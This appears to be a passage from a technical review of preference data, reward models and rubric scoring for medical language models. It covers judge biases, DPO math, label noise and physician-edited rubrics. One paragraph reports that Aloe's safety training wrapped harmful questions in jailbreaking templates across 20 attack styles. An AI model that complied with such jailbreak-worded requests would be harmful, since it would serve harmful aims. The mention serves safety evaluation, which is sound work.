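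Dropping ties still leaves pairs in which the judge's preference was weak, and a pair scored 5 and 4 counts as much as a pair scored 5 and 1. The advantage of keeping all the untied pairs is that the reward model trains on middling answers as both chosen and rejected examples. An answer that scored 4, for instance, is chosen over a 3 and rejected in favor of a 5.

The team had limited computing power, so it kept only one pair per instruction for DPO. It used the top-ranked answer as the chosen completion and a random lower-ranked answer as the rejected one. Suppose that three answers to the warfarin question score 5, four score 4, and one, which misses the interaction, scores 3. Of the 28 possible pairs, 19 have different scores. The DPO rule keeps only one of these, pairing a 5 with a random choice from the five lower-scoring answers. There is a four-in-five chance that the rejected answer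 is a 4, which would leave the dangerous answer out of training. A rule that always rejected the worst answer would include it every time, but would produce many easy pairs and few close ones.

When several answers tied for the top rank or score, the rule favoured GPT-4's. In the example, if GPT-4 Turbo wrote one of the three answers that scored 5, its answer is always the chosen one. The other two are dropped from the data, since the rule also never uses a top-ranked answer as the rejected one. Over thousands of such questions, GPT-4's style becomes more common among the chosen answers. A model trained on these pairs gets a consistent signal to imitate that style, even on questions where it made no difference to the score.

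Choosing at random among the tied answers would avoid this. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a rule for a general-purpose model. The developers sampled four answers to each prompt, scored them with gpt-oss-120b, and paired a random answer from those with the highest score with one or two random answers from those with the lowest.

### Other ways to form a pair

*Hippocrates* (Acikgoz, İnce et al., 2024) reused patient questions that the ChatDoctor project had already paired with one reply each from a doctor, ChatGPT and ChatDoctor. GPT-4 picked the best reply to each question, following instructions adapted from those that physicians had used to assess an earlier Google model. The labelling cost $120 and produced 15,258 preference samples.

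Two doctors then judged 250 of the samples under the same instructions. GPT-4 agreed with one doctor on 68.9 percent of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.376) and with the other on 83.6 percent (0.672). The doctors agreed with each other on 70.8 percent (0.416). Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could make costly labelling by doctors unnecessary. GPT-4 did agree with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other, or more often. But the doctors chose differently on 29 percent of the samples, so a label that matches one of them may reflect that doctor's taste in replies as much as medical quality.

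Training on these pairs lowered the average score on medical exams from 53.0 to 52.5 for one model and from 61.1 to 59.6 for the other. The team left preference training out of its final models. The pairs may still have improved the replies in ways that exams don't measure.

In *Aqulia-Med LLM*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used two methods to build 12,727 preference pairs. For 9,019 of them, GPT-4 wrote a new answer in the role of a helpful doctor, then judged whether its answer or the original was better on fluency, relevance, completeness and medical proficiency. GPT-4 was therefore judging its own work, and at least two of these criteria favor the long, smooth answers it tends to write.

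The other 3,708 pairs came from exam questions and needed no judge. The correct option became the chosen answer, and a random wrong option became the rejected one. Zhao and colleagues added these pairs to keep the model from losing medical knowledge during preference training. Both answers have the same format and differ only in content, so training can't favour one tone over another. But a random wrong option may be easy to reject, and bare options don't teach the model to explain its answers.

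A builder can also create a preference pair by making a good answer worse. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) describes 130,852 records in which GPT-4o wrote a "marginally wrong" version of each good answer to serve as the rejected one. The prompt named one of twelve error types at random. Five concern content: factual inaccuracy, partial correctness, logical flaws, misinterpretation and simplistic reasoning. The other seven mostly concern form, such as spelling, grammar, excessive length and excessive brevity. If GPT-4o received each type equally often, more than half of the pairs train for presentation. Including both overlong and overly short answers is a sensible precaution, since it means that neither the longer nor the shorter answer is always preferred.

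Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024), in *Med42-v2*, used general-purpose preference data to train a clinical model that would follow users' instructions and answer medical questions that general models often refuse. They trained it in three stages on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI preferences, and Snorkel-DPO. For Snorkel-DPO, the open model Mistral-7B wrote five answers to each prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and the worst. The Snorkel-DPO developers updated their model after each of three rounds of 20,000 prompts, so later rounds' answers came from an improved model. Med42-v2 is built on Llama 3, however, so its Snorkel-DPO training data came from successive versions of a different model.

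The alignment data for Aloe combine several of these sources. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used 103,000 medical pairs from UltraMedical, 141,000 general preference pairs and about 16,800 samples on safety and ethics. They give the total as 276,000 in one place and 262,000 in another, and they trained on 251,956 in the first stage. The UltraMedical portion has about one pair per instruction, so it probably keeps the rule that settles ties in GPT-4's favour.

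Aloe's second stage used only adversarial prompts. The team put the safety questions into jailbreaking templates, which word a harmful request so that a model complies with it, and added 61,000 adversarial examples in 20 attack styles. In an independent test, the larger Llama-based Aloe model responded unsafely to 7 percent of attacks, compared with 15 percent for Meta's own version. The smaller Aloe model did worse than Meta's smaller version, at 22 percent compared with 17 percent. These pairs teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is a different skill from noticing that an ordinary answer omits a drug interaction.

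### What a judge rewards besides good medicine

A judge model can favour an answer for its length, its position in the prompt or its resemblance to the judge's own writing. In medicine, length is the hardest of these to separate from quality. Zhang and colleagues told the human experts who checked some of their pairs that a longer response is not necessarily better. Their GPT-4 prompt omits this warning and lists "richness of information" among the ranking criteria.

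The LLM-jp-4 developers dealt with length by dropping pairs in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits how much longer the winner can be, but the longer answer can still win most of the remaining pairs. The filter would probably also discard the warfarin pair, in which the chosen answer has 61 words and the rejected one has 31, even though much of the extra length is a list of bleeding signs that mean the patient should go to hospital. For medical data, it may be better to keep such pairs and add others in which the shorter answer is the safer one.

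The order in which answers are listed can change the verdict when the judge model has no consistent preference between them. Suppose the judge picks the same answer in either order for 80 of 100 pairs, and picks whichever answer comes first for the other 20. If the dataset builder always lists GPT-4's answer first, it wins all 20 of those pairs. Judging each pair again with the answers swapped would reverse those 20 verdicts, and the builder could drop them or count them as ties, but this doubles the number of calls. Eight answers in one prompt can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so a builder can only shuffle the list and perhaps score it a few times.

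Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may favour its own answers, but they don't measure how much. Instead, they use a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. This seems a weak remedy, because the newer version comes from the same developer and probably shares many of the older one's tendencies. A judge from another model family would be a better check, and agreement between judges from two or three families would be better still.

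GPT-4's agreement with a doctor in the *Hippocrates* check doesn't rule out length bias, because they could both have preferred the longer reply. A more direct test would be to have doctors write short and long versions of the same advice, then count how often the judge scores the long one higher.

### When the reference answer always wins

Builders can avoid the judge by marking a trusted answer, such as a doctor's reply or a dataset's reference answer, as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. This takes little effort, and the chosen answer is usually correct, but the two answers also differ in style in almost every pair.

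*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn from such pairs. It used vision-language models, which answered questions about X-rays and other scans. The reference answers were short and structured, while the models wrote longer explanations.

DPO's arithmetic shows why this matters. For a question x, DPO gives an answer y the implicit reward

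r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training and β is a constant. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, so training widens the gap between the two rewards. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and the gap can therefore grow through many small changes. With β at 0.1, making each of the 100 tokens in a long rejected answer about 10 percent less probable widens the gap by 1. That cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, and the model need not have corrected a single medical fact.

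The experiments showed this effect. Reward accuracy, which is how often the model gives the reference answer a higher reward than its own, rose during training. The model's answers shrank to the length of the references, but its medical accuracy stalled. In one example, the question was whether the costophrenic angles, the corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs, were preserved on a chest X-ray. The original model correctly answered yes and explained why, but after DPO it answered "No".

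To remove the difference in style, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues edited the model's own answers. If an answer was wrong, they replaced only the wrong phrase, then used the corrected version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. If it was right, they used the original as the chosen answer and a copy edited to include a plausible error as the rejected one. They also tried pairs in which both answers followed the short reference format. The table gives the accuracy of one model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, after DPO on each kind of pair. SLAKE and VQA-RAD are sets of questions about medical images. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

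| Preference pairs | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.3 | 47.5 | 68.6 | 40.5 |
| Reference chosen over model's answer | 73.6 | 47.8 | 70.9 | 38.9 |
| Both in reference style | 80.8 | 52.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Both in the model's style | 79.4 | 55.4 | 71.7 | 39.5 |

Pairs with mismatched styles helped a little on closed questions and hardly at all on open ones, where the model has to state the finding itself. Matching the styles helped on every measure, whichever style the two answers shared. This suggests that the difference in style within each pair was a bigger problem than the use of text the model hadn't written. On VQA-RAD, matching both answers to the reference style worked better than matching them to the model's own. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues point out that answers in that dataset are short,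 which leaves little difference in style to remove. This would explain why using the model's own style helped so little there, but not why using the reference style helped more.

Matched pairs work better because most of their text is identical. Up to the first changed word, both answers have the same tokens in the same context, so those tokens' contributions to the two rewards cancel exactly. Training can then widen the gap between the rewards only through the changed phrase and the text after it. If the answers differ only in "left lung" and "right lung", training has to focus on which side of the chest is correct.

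However, better pairs don't guarantee a better model. Plain DPO raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's average across three benchmarks from 61.2 to 64.5 but lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's from 63.2 to 62.7. The team's own training method, which rewards only the phrases that differ and also uses images with the relevant area blurred by noise, raised the averages to 69.7 and 67.4, respectively.

### Learning from the model's own answers

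An easier way to reduce differences in style is to use on-policy data, where both completions come from the model being trained. They tend to have similar length, format and phrasing, so a difference in score is more likely to reflect content. The rejected answers also contain mistakes that this model makes. Training a Llama model to avoid one of Mixtral's errors does little if the Llama model would never have made it.

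Most of UltraMedical's original pairs are off-policy, meaning the answers came from models other than the one being trained. Zhang and colleagues blame this for the small gains from DPO, which raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average on medical exams from 75.9 to 77.3. They then sampled five answers per instruction from the model itself and scored them with their reward model. For exam questions, they paired the highest-scoring correct answer with the lowest-scoring incorrect one, and for open-ended questions, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

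Training on these pairs instead gave an average of 77.5. The 0.2-point improvement is too small to show much, and the on-policy version also used a different judge and added a check against the gold label. A fair comparison would use the same judge and the same check for both versions.

Sampling from the model also makes the outcome depend heavily on who or what scores the samples. A model that scores its own answers tends to rate its own errors favorably. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a separate judge. The model in training writes five answers, and the judge ranks them using information from other tools, including web search for text tasks. A second check sends weak pairs back for another attempt with revised prompts. For text tasks, though, GPT-4o both ranked the answers and checked the resulting pairs, so the check may miss errors made in the ranking.

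A judge can choose a correct answer only if the model wrote one. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard question on each independent attempt, all five attempts fail 59 percent of the time. When that happens, UltraMedical's rule produces no pair for an exam question, but for an open-ended question it still marks the least bad answer as chosen. Editing the model's answers, as in the imaging experiments, can supply the missing correct answer, but only if someone already knows it.

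## Training a medical reward model and labelling with it

A reward model trained on preference pairs can score answers that no judge has compared. Developers can use it to label new training data or to choose among several answers to one question. The results depend on the preference labels used to train the reward model and on the strength of the model that writes the answers.

### From pairs to scores

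Developers usually build a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it for one pass over their medical pairs, along with general preference data on chat, safety and reasoning.

A pair records which answer won but not what score either answer should get. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of answers A and B to question x, then

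P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any score difference into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over all the pairs. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

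Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. If an answer about warfarin scores 4 and an answer about headaches scores 2, that doesn't show that the warfarin answer is better or that it is safe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the model can't represent a tie and that it reduces every kind of quality to one number. A thorough answer with a small safety problem can score the same as a safe but thin one.

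Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss, but in place of a reward model's score it has the implicit reward introduced earlier, β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. That formula comes from reinforcement learning, where developers typically look for the model that earns the highest average reward minus β times its divergence from the starting copy, π_ref. The solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

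where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss produces the DPO loss. DPO therefore makes the same assumptions about preferences as a reward model and is exposed to the same errors in the labels.

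### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose that in a large set of pairs one answer is clearly better, but the judge has flipped 20 percent of the labels at random. If the reward model gives the better answer a lead of Δ, the average loss is

−0.8 log σ(Δ) − 0.2 log σ(−Δ)

With 20 percent of labels flipped, the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.8, so the best lead for the better answer is Δ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. This lead is the same whether the worse answer contains a clumsy sentence or a lethal dose. If no labels were flipped, the loss would keep falling as the lead grew. For a flip rate of ε, the best lead is ln((1 − ε) / ε), which is 2.94 at 5 percent, 0.41 at 40 percent and zero at 50 percent.

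Random label flips shrink the scores but preserve their order, so with enough data the better answer still scores higher. Individual wrong labels can do more damage during training. Each pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is here the score of the answer labelled as the winner minus the score of the other answer. This factor is 0.05 if the labelled winner already leads by 3 and 0.95 if it trails by 3. *ROPO* (2024) warns that this weighting amplifies wrong labels in DPO, because the model may score the labelled winner lower precisely because the label is wrong.

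*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes a conservative loss that treats every label as having a probability ε of being wrong. The loss has the same form as the expression above, with ε in place of 0.2, so it stops the lead from growing without limit. But it assumes that errors are random, and a judge model's errors often follow a pattern.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs, 200 of them about drug interactions, and gets 20 percent wrong. If the errors are random, the right answer still wins most of the time in every subject. But if all 200 errors fall on the interaction pairs, perhaps because the judge favours a reassuring tone, the reward model learns to score the dangerous answer higher, since no labels on that subject are correct. Ten times as much data from the same judge would only strengthen the error.

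The usual test, which uses new pairs labelled by the same judge, would also fail to detect consistent errors. A reward model that has learned them could score 100 percent, even though it is more dangerous than one trained on random errors, whose expected score would be at most about 80 percent.

Shared features of style are a likely source of such errors. If most of the winning answers are detailed or polite, a reward model may give those features more weight even where they are irrelevant, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Researchers can check for this by adding terms for style to the Bradley-Terry equation. *MedArena* (2026) added terms for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations when analysing the votes of 305 clinicians who compared models' answers. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, which suggests that style had little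 effect on the ranking from clinicians' votes. The result does not show how much style affects GPT-4's choices.

### UltraMedical's reward model against the experts

To test their reward model, Zhang and colleagues held back 1,000 pairs from training and asked experts to review them. The result, Medical RewardBench, has 777 pairs in four groups:

- Easy (238 pairs): GPT-4 Turbo's answer against one from GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.
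- Hard (196): answers with the highest and nearly the highest scores.
- Length (180): a Llama 3 70B answer against a Llama 3 8B answer of the same length but with a much lower score.
- Human (163): pairs on which the experts' choice differed from GPT-4's.

The paper describes three experts, each with at least three years of biomedical research experience, and says a pair was kept only if two of them agreed. The *Supplementary Material for UltraMedical* mentions only "a human expert".

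The experts overruled GPT-4 on 21 percent of the pairs that remained, close to the noise rate in the example above. This is only a rough estimate of GPT-4's error rate. The review page showed GPT-4's score, rank and explanation beside each answer, which may have led the experts to defer to it and so lowered the figure, while the deliberate inclusion of close pairs would raise it. The instructions told the experts that answers were "generally always" safe, so the benchmark is a weak test of safety.

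The table gives the share of pairs on which each reward model scored the experts' choice higher. The average weights the four groups equally.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Length | Human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 90.3 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 75.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 89.5 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 92.9 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 73.6 | 76.0 |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B | 95.8 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 74.9 | 78.5 |
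| UltraMedRM-8B (medical) | 94.1 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 80.5 |

Medical training helped most on the Length group, where the medical model got 139 of 180 pairs right and the best general model got 127. On the Hard group, the medical model did no better than the general models. On the Human group, it led by four pairs out of 163.

The Human result is surprising because a perfect copy of GPT-4's preferences would get every one of those pairs wrong. The medical reward model was trained on GPT-4's labels, yet it agreed with the experts on 77.3 percent of the pairs, compared with about 70 to 75 percent for general reward models. Many of GPT-4's errors here were therefore probably random mistakes that averaged out over 1.8 million pairs. The remaining 23 percent may include errors that the reward model learned from GPT-4.

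On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the medical model averaged 85.5 and PairRM-LLaMA3-8B averaged 87.1. Zhang and colleagues suspect that general reward models had overfitted to such tests, since their scores differed much less on medical pairs. Later results fit that suspicion. Reward models score about 20 points lower on the second version of RewardBench, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and *RewardBench 2* (2025) emphasizes its use of new human-written prompts. But the second version is also harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

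Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, relabelled UltraMedical's preference data using written criteria and trained new reward models on it. These scored between 81.6 and 84.3 on UltraMedical's benchmark, compared with a baseline of 80.53. That baseline matches the 2024 result for a model built on Llama 3, whereas the new models use the more recent Qwen3-8B, so some of the improvement may come from the newer base model.

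The reward model ProMedical-RM takes a criterion c as an extra input and gives each answer a score r(y | x, c). One pair of answers becomes several training examples, and an answer can win on completeness but lose on safety. Physicians judged the test cases, and the overall ranking put safety first. ProMedical-RM ranked 86.6 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 76.4 percent for GPT-5 and 59.0 percent for PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, the best general model in UltraMedical's test. ProMedical-RM had an advantage because its training data came from the same pipeline as the test. Even so, PairRM's low score suggests that a respectable result on Medical RewardBench is weak evidence about safety.

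### Picking the best of N answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For multiple-choice questions, majority voting is a simpler method that picks the option most answers reach. Voting doesn't work for the warfarin question, because ten free-text answers would probably all be different.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on nine medical exams. The table shows average accuracy for their models trained on a mix of medical and general data.

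| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Medical reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 75.9 | 78.4 | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| 8B after DPO | 77.3 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| 70B after supervised fine-tuning | 84.3 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| 70B after DPO | 85.6 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

The medical reward model beat voting for the fine-tuned 8B model but trailed voting by 1.6 points for the 70B model. After DPO, it no longer beat voting for the 8B model either. DPO had already trained that model on GPT-4's preferences, which may have left less for the reward model to improve. The general reward model sometimes made results worse, lowering the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 68.6 with a single answer to 62.9.

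A simplified case shows why a reward model can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. Suppose the sampled answers to each question split between one right and one wrong option, and answers reaching the same option get similar scores, so the reward model is in effect choosing between the two options. If it chooses correctly 80 percent of the time, it beats majority voting only when the majority is wrong on more than 20 percent of these questions. A stronger model's majority is probably wrong less often. To be useful, a reward model has to be right more often than the majority on questions where the model's answers disagree, and a high average score on a pairwise benchmark doesn't establish that.

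### Labelling the next round of training data

Developers can also turn the scores into new preference pairs. They sample several answers to each question from the current model, score them, pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and train on the pairs. They then repeat this with the updated model so that the new pairs reflect its current mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues had the computing power for only one round. The 8B model averaged 77.51 after it, barely above the 77.29 it reached with DPO on the original pairs. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the reward-labelled pairs replaced the original ones.

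Even the small gain of 0.22 points depends on weighting the nine tests equally, although they range from 100 to 4,183 questions. Reward-labelled training did worse by 0.9 points on MedMCQA and 0.7 on MedQA, the two largest tests. Its biggest gain was 4.4 points, on a test of 135 anatomy questions. If every question counts equally instead, accuracy falls from about 69.3 to 68.7 percent.

This experiment is also a limited test of the reward model as a labeller. For exam questions, the gold label determined which answers could be chosen and which could be rejected, and the reward model only picked one from each group. For open-ended questions, the reward model alone determined both picks, but multiple-choice tests don't measure how well the trained model answers such questions.

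*MAPLE* (2026) describes a training loop that needs no gold labels. The model generates several chains of reasoning for a question, a reward model scores each step, and a vote weighted by those scores produces a provisional answer. Training then rewards the model for reaching that answer. If most of the chains share a mistake that the reward model misses, the wrong answer becomes the label.

A weaker scorer is likely to be more useful for training than for selecting answers. In selection, one wrong score can directly produce a wrong answer. Training pools thousands of scores, so random errors partly cancel and a strong model can end up better than its labels. *C-MIG* (2026) describes rewards from a teacher model as limited by the teacher's competence. That seems right for the teacher's consistent errors but too pessimistic for random ones.

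In UltraMedical, Zhang and colleagues write that their reward model still helped preference training at 70B. Their main results list reward-labelled runs only for the 8B model, so the paper doesn't settle whether the benefit holds at the larger size.

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

A process reward model scores every step in a chain of reasoning, so it can catch errors even when the final answer is correct. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, built one from 11,678 exam questions, mostly from MedQA. They sampled 16 chains per question and had a larger language model mark each step as correct or incorrect. They gave this larger model the correct answer to the question and passages retrieved from guidelines, textbooks and other medical sources.

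They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the marks. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and rᵢ is the predicted probability that step i is correct, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

The score for the whole chain is its lowest step score, so one bad step gives the whole chain a low score. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, rᵢ can be interpreted without comparing it to other scores.

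An older method labels each reasoning step by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often the continuations reach the gold label. In one MedQA case, a woman with an overactive thyroid has bulging eyes and double vision. The first two steps of the reasoning correctly connect her symptoms to thyroid disease, but a later step wrongly attributes them to overactive nerves instead of tissue swelling in the eye socket. The older method marked the first two steps as poor because continuations from them almost always ended in the wrong answer. Med-PRM uses a judge instead, which marked both steps as correct, as did a medical expert.

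Experts annotated 180 steps from only six questions. On hard questions, the judge's labels had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' labels, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for two versions of the continuation method. Yun and colleagues say their dataset cost under $20, compared with $20,000 for UltraMedical, but the larger sum also paid for writing and answering hundreds of thousands of questions.

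They combined the scores and votes in a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all chains that reach the same option and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose five chains choose B with scores of 0.3 each, three choose C with 0.8 each and one chooses D with 0.9. Majority voting picks B, best-of-N picks D and the weighted vote picks C, whose total is 2.4. The table shows accuracy on MedQA with 64 chains per question.

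| Model writing the answers | Average single answer | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.8 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| UltraMedical-8B | 67.5 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 79.9 |
| Meerkat-8B | 66.7 | 76.0 | 80.0 | 80.4 |

More than half of each improvement comes from voting alone. The reward model adds another 3.4 to 4.3 points in the weighted vote, a much clearer gain than UltraMedical's. All of these models are 8B, though, so the results don't show whether the reward model would help a stronger model.

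Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MedS3*, kept the continuation method but tried to correct a different fault in it. A model can make a false statement and still reach the right answer, so counting any step that can lead to success as correct lets errors through. If vᵢ is the share of continuations from step i that succeed, their label for a step that lowers this share is

yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ − max(0, vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₊₁)⌉

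where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the share falls from 0.8 to 0.4 at one step and to 0.2 at the next. The first of these steps gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which rounds up to 0, so the label is "incorrect". If the share had recovered to 0.9, the label would have been 1.

The 8B model's average across 11 tests rose from 59.0 to 62.7 after one round of training on its own successful chains, and to 68.4 after a second. The second round also added DPO, so repeating the same training doesn't alone explain the gain. Using the process reward model to pick the best of 32 answers raised the average to 73.1, but the earlier scores used only one answer per question.

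In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested step-level scorers on 6,500 questions, each with a correct reasoning chain and a copy containing planted errors. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the chains. The main score averages how well a model identifies incorrect steps and how well it identifies correct ones. Med-PRM scored 56.1 because it caught 83.8 percent of the incorrect steps but also flagged many correct ones. GPT-5.4, the best of 20 prompted judge models, scored 75.4. An 8B model trained on the benchmark's training questions scored 86.6, but it had the advantage of training on the same kinds of planted error.

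That model caught 97.5 percent of steps with altered numbers but only 68.8 percent of those with a missing safety check and 53.4 percent of those with a missing prerequisite. For the warfarin question, it would be more likely to flag a wrong dose than a failure to ask about other drugs. Training without physician review cut 6.6 percentage points from the share of bad steps caught and raised the share of correct chains with a false alarm from 2.1 to 5.6 percent.

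Being good at finding planted errors helped only a little with choosing answers. Zheng and colleagues used their reward model to select among 64 chains in six combinations of model and exam. Picking the highest-scoring chain did worse than majority voting in five of the six. Weighting the votes by score beat plain voting in all six, but by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Med-PRM scored much lower on the benchmark, yet it improved on majority voting by 4.2 points for UltraMedical-8B on MedQA. The two experiments were set up differently, and Med-PRM also consults retrieved documents, which may matter more for choosing an answer than for spotting a planted error.

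A scorer also needs access to the relevant evidence. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) compared four step-level scorers for training models on medical images, and GPT-5-mini gave the best average results. Med-PRM receives only text, so it couldn't check whether a step described the scan correctly. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), which is unrelated to UltraMedical's similarly named benchmark, provides 1,026 expert-annotated cases for testing scorers on medical images.

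Some newer systems don't use a trained scorer. In *FaithMed* (2026), a judge model checks each step against the criteria that apply to it and compares it with other steps taken in a similar situation. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses fixed rules instead of a judge model for one task, assessing the risk of bias in medical studies. Training with these rules gave F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, up to 20 percent higher than those of leading models and 6.5 percent higher than those from training that checked only the final answer. Fixed rules don't have a judge model's bias toward long or polite answers, but they only work for tasks whose guidelines already spell out each decision, and most patients' questions have no such guidelines.

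## Scoring answers with physician-edited rubrics

Where no guideline specifies each decision, developers can write a rubric for each question. A judge model then checks the answer against each rubric item instead of giving it a single score.

### From one score to a checklist

UltraMedical's five-point scale combined accuracy with tone in a single score, so a model trained on those scores can't separate the two. A checklist can score them separately, and it also gives the judge easier questions. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models' verdicts with people's on 940 criteria and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.80 for models with 30 billion parameters or more. MeditronFO's judge reached only 0.583 against clinicians when it compared whole answers, though the material was different. But a judge and a person can agree that an answer meets a criterion even if that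 criterion doesn't belong in the rubric.

Developers mostly use rubric scores for reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores each one, and an optimiser makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above the group's average. Training a model to imitate good answers may not be enough. In a pilot study for ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 9,000 answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions with the official rubrics in its prompt, then fine-tuned a small model on those answers. The small model's score on those questions rose from 41.3 to about 52 percent, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement.

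*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning the judge's verdicts into a reward:

R = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σ(positive wᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1. Any result below 0 counts as 0.

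Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and is feeding a little less than usual. The rubric and both answers in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to an emergency department now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Advises against giving medicine unless a clinician recommends it | 3 | Yes | Yes |
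| Uses calm, plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 4 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature accurately | 3 | No | Yes |
| Advises the parent to keep offering feeds | 3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests waiting at home to see if the fever passes | −10 | No | No |

At this age, a fever can be the only early sign of a serious bacterial infection, so the referral is the most important part of the answer. Answer A includes the referral and scores (10 + 3 + 2) / 25 = 0.60. Answer B omits it but meets all five minor criteria, and also scores 15 / 25 = 0.60. Raising the referral's weight to 30 would change the scores to 0.78 for A and 0.33 for B, but whoever sets the weights has to know which criterion is critical.

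If answer B also suggested waiting at home, its score would fall to 5 / 25 = 0.20. Some developers leave out negative criteria, in which case this advice would not lower the score. Li and colleagues dropped them because judge models assess negative criteria less accurately. Their model scored 66.2 on HealthBench when trained without negative criteria and 63.2 when trained with them.

### How ClinAlign's physicians worked

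ClinAlign's questions come from public collections of human preferences, including Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. GPT-5.1 sorted 103,575 questions and kept the 7,034 (6.8 percent) that needed clinical or biomedical knowledge.

Three physicians independently chose between the two answers to each question. They were unanimous on 55.2 percent of the questions and split two to one on the rest, so on average any two of them agreed about 70 percent of the time. Their choices matched the original users' preferences 60 to 64 percent of the time. Physicians therefore agreed with each other only 6 to 10 percentage points more often than they agreed with users.

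Lyu and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.47. If the physicians had only two options, 70 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.40, so they may have had a third, such as calling a tie.

The choice made by most of the three physicians became the label, which overruled one of them on about 3,150 questions. GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the label, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician marked wrong, unclear or missing criteria, and a second checked the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round of review.

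The physicians settled 5,297 rubrics (75.3 percent) in one round, 1,083 in two and 654 in three. The first round included the first physician's corrections to GPT-5.1's draft, so the draft may have contained errors even when the rubric was settled in one round.

The drafting prompt calls for a description of each criterion but not a weight. If training weights all criteria equally, referring the infant counts the same as giving advice about feeding. Answer A would then score 3 / 6 = 0.50, while answer B, the more dangerous one, would score 5 / 6 = 0.83.

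### From edited rubrics to 119 principles

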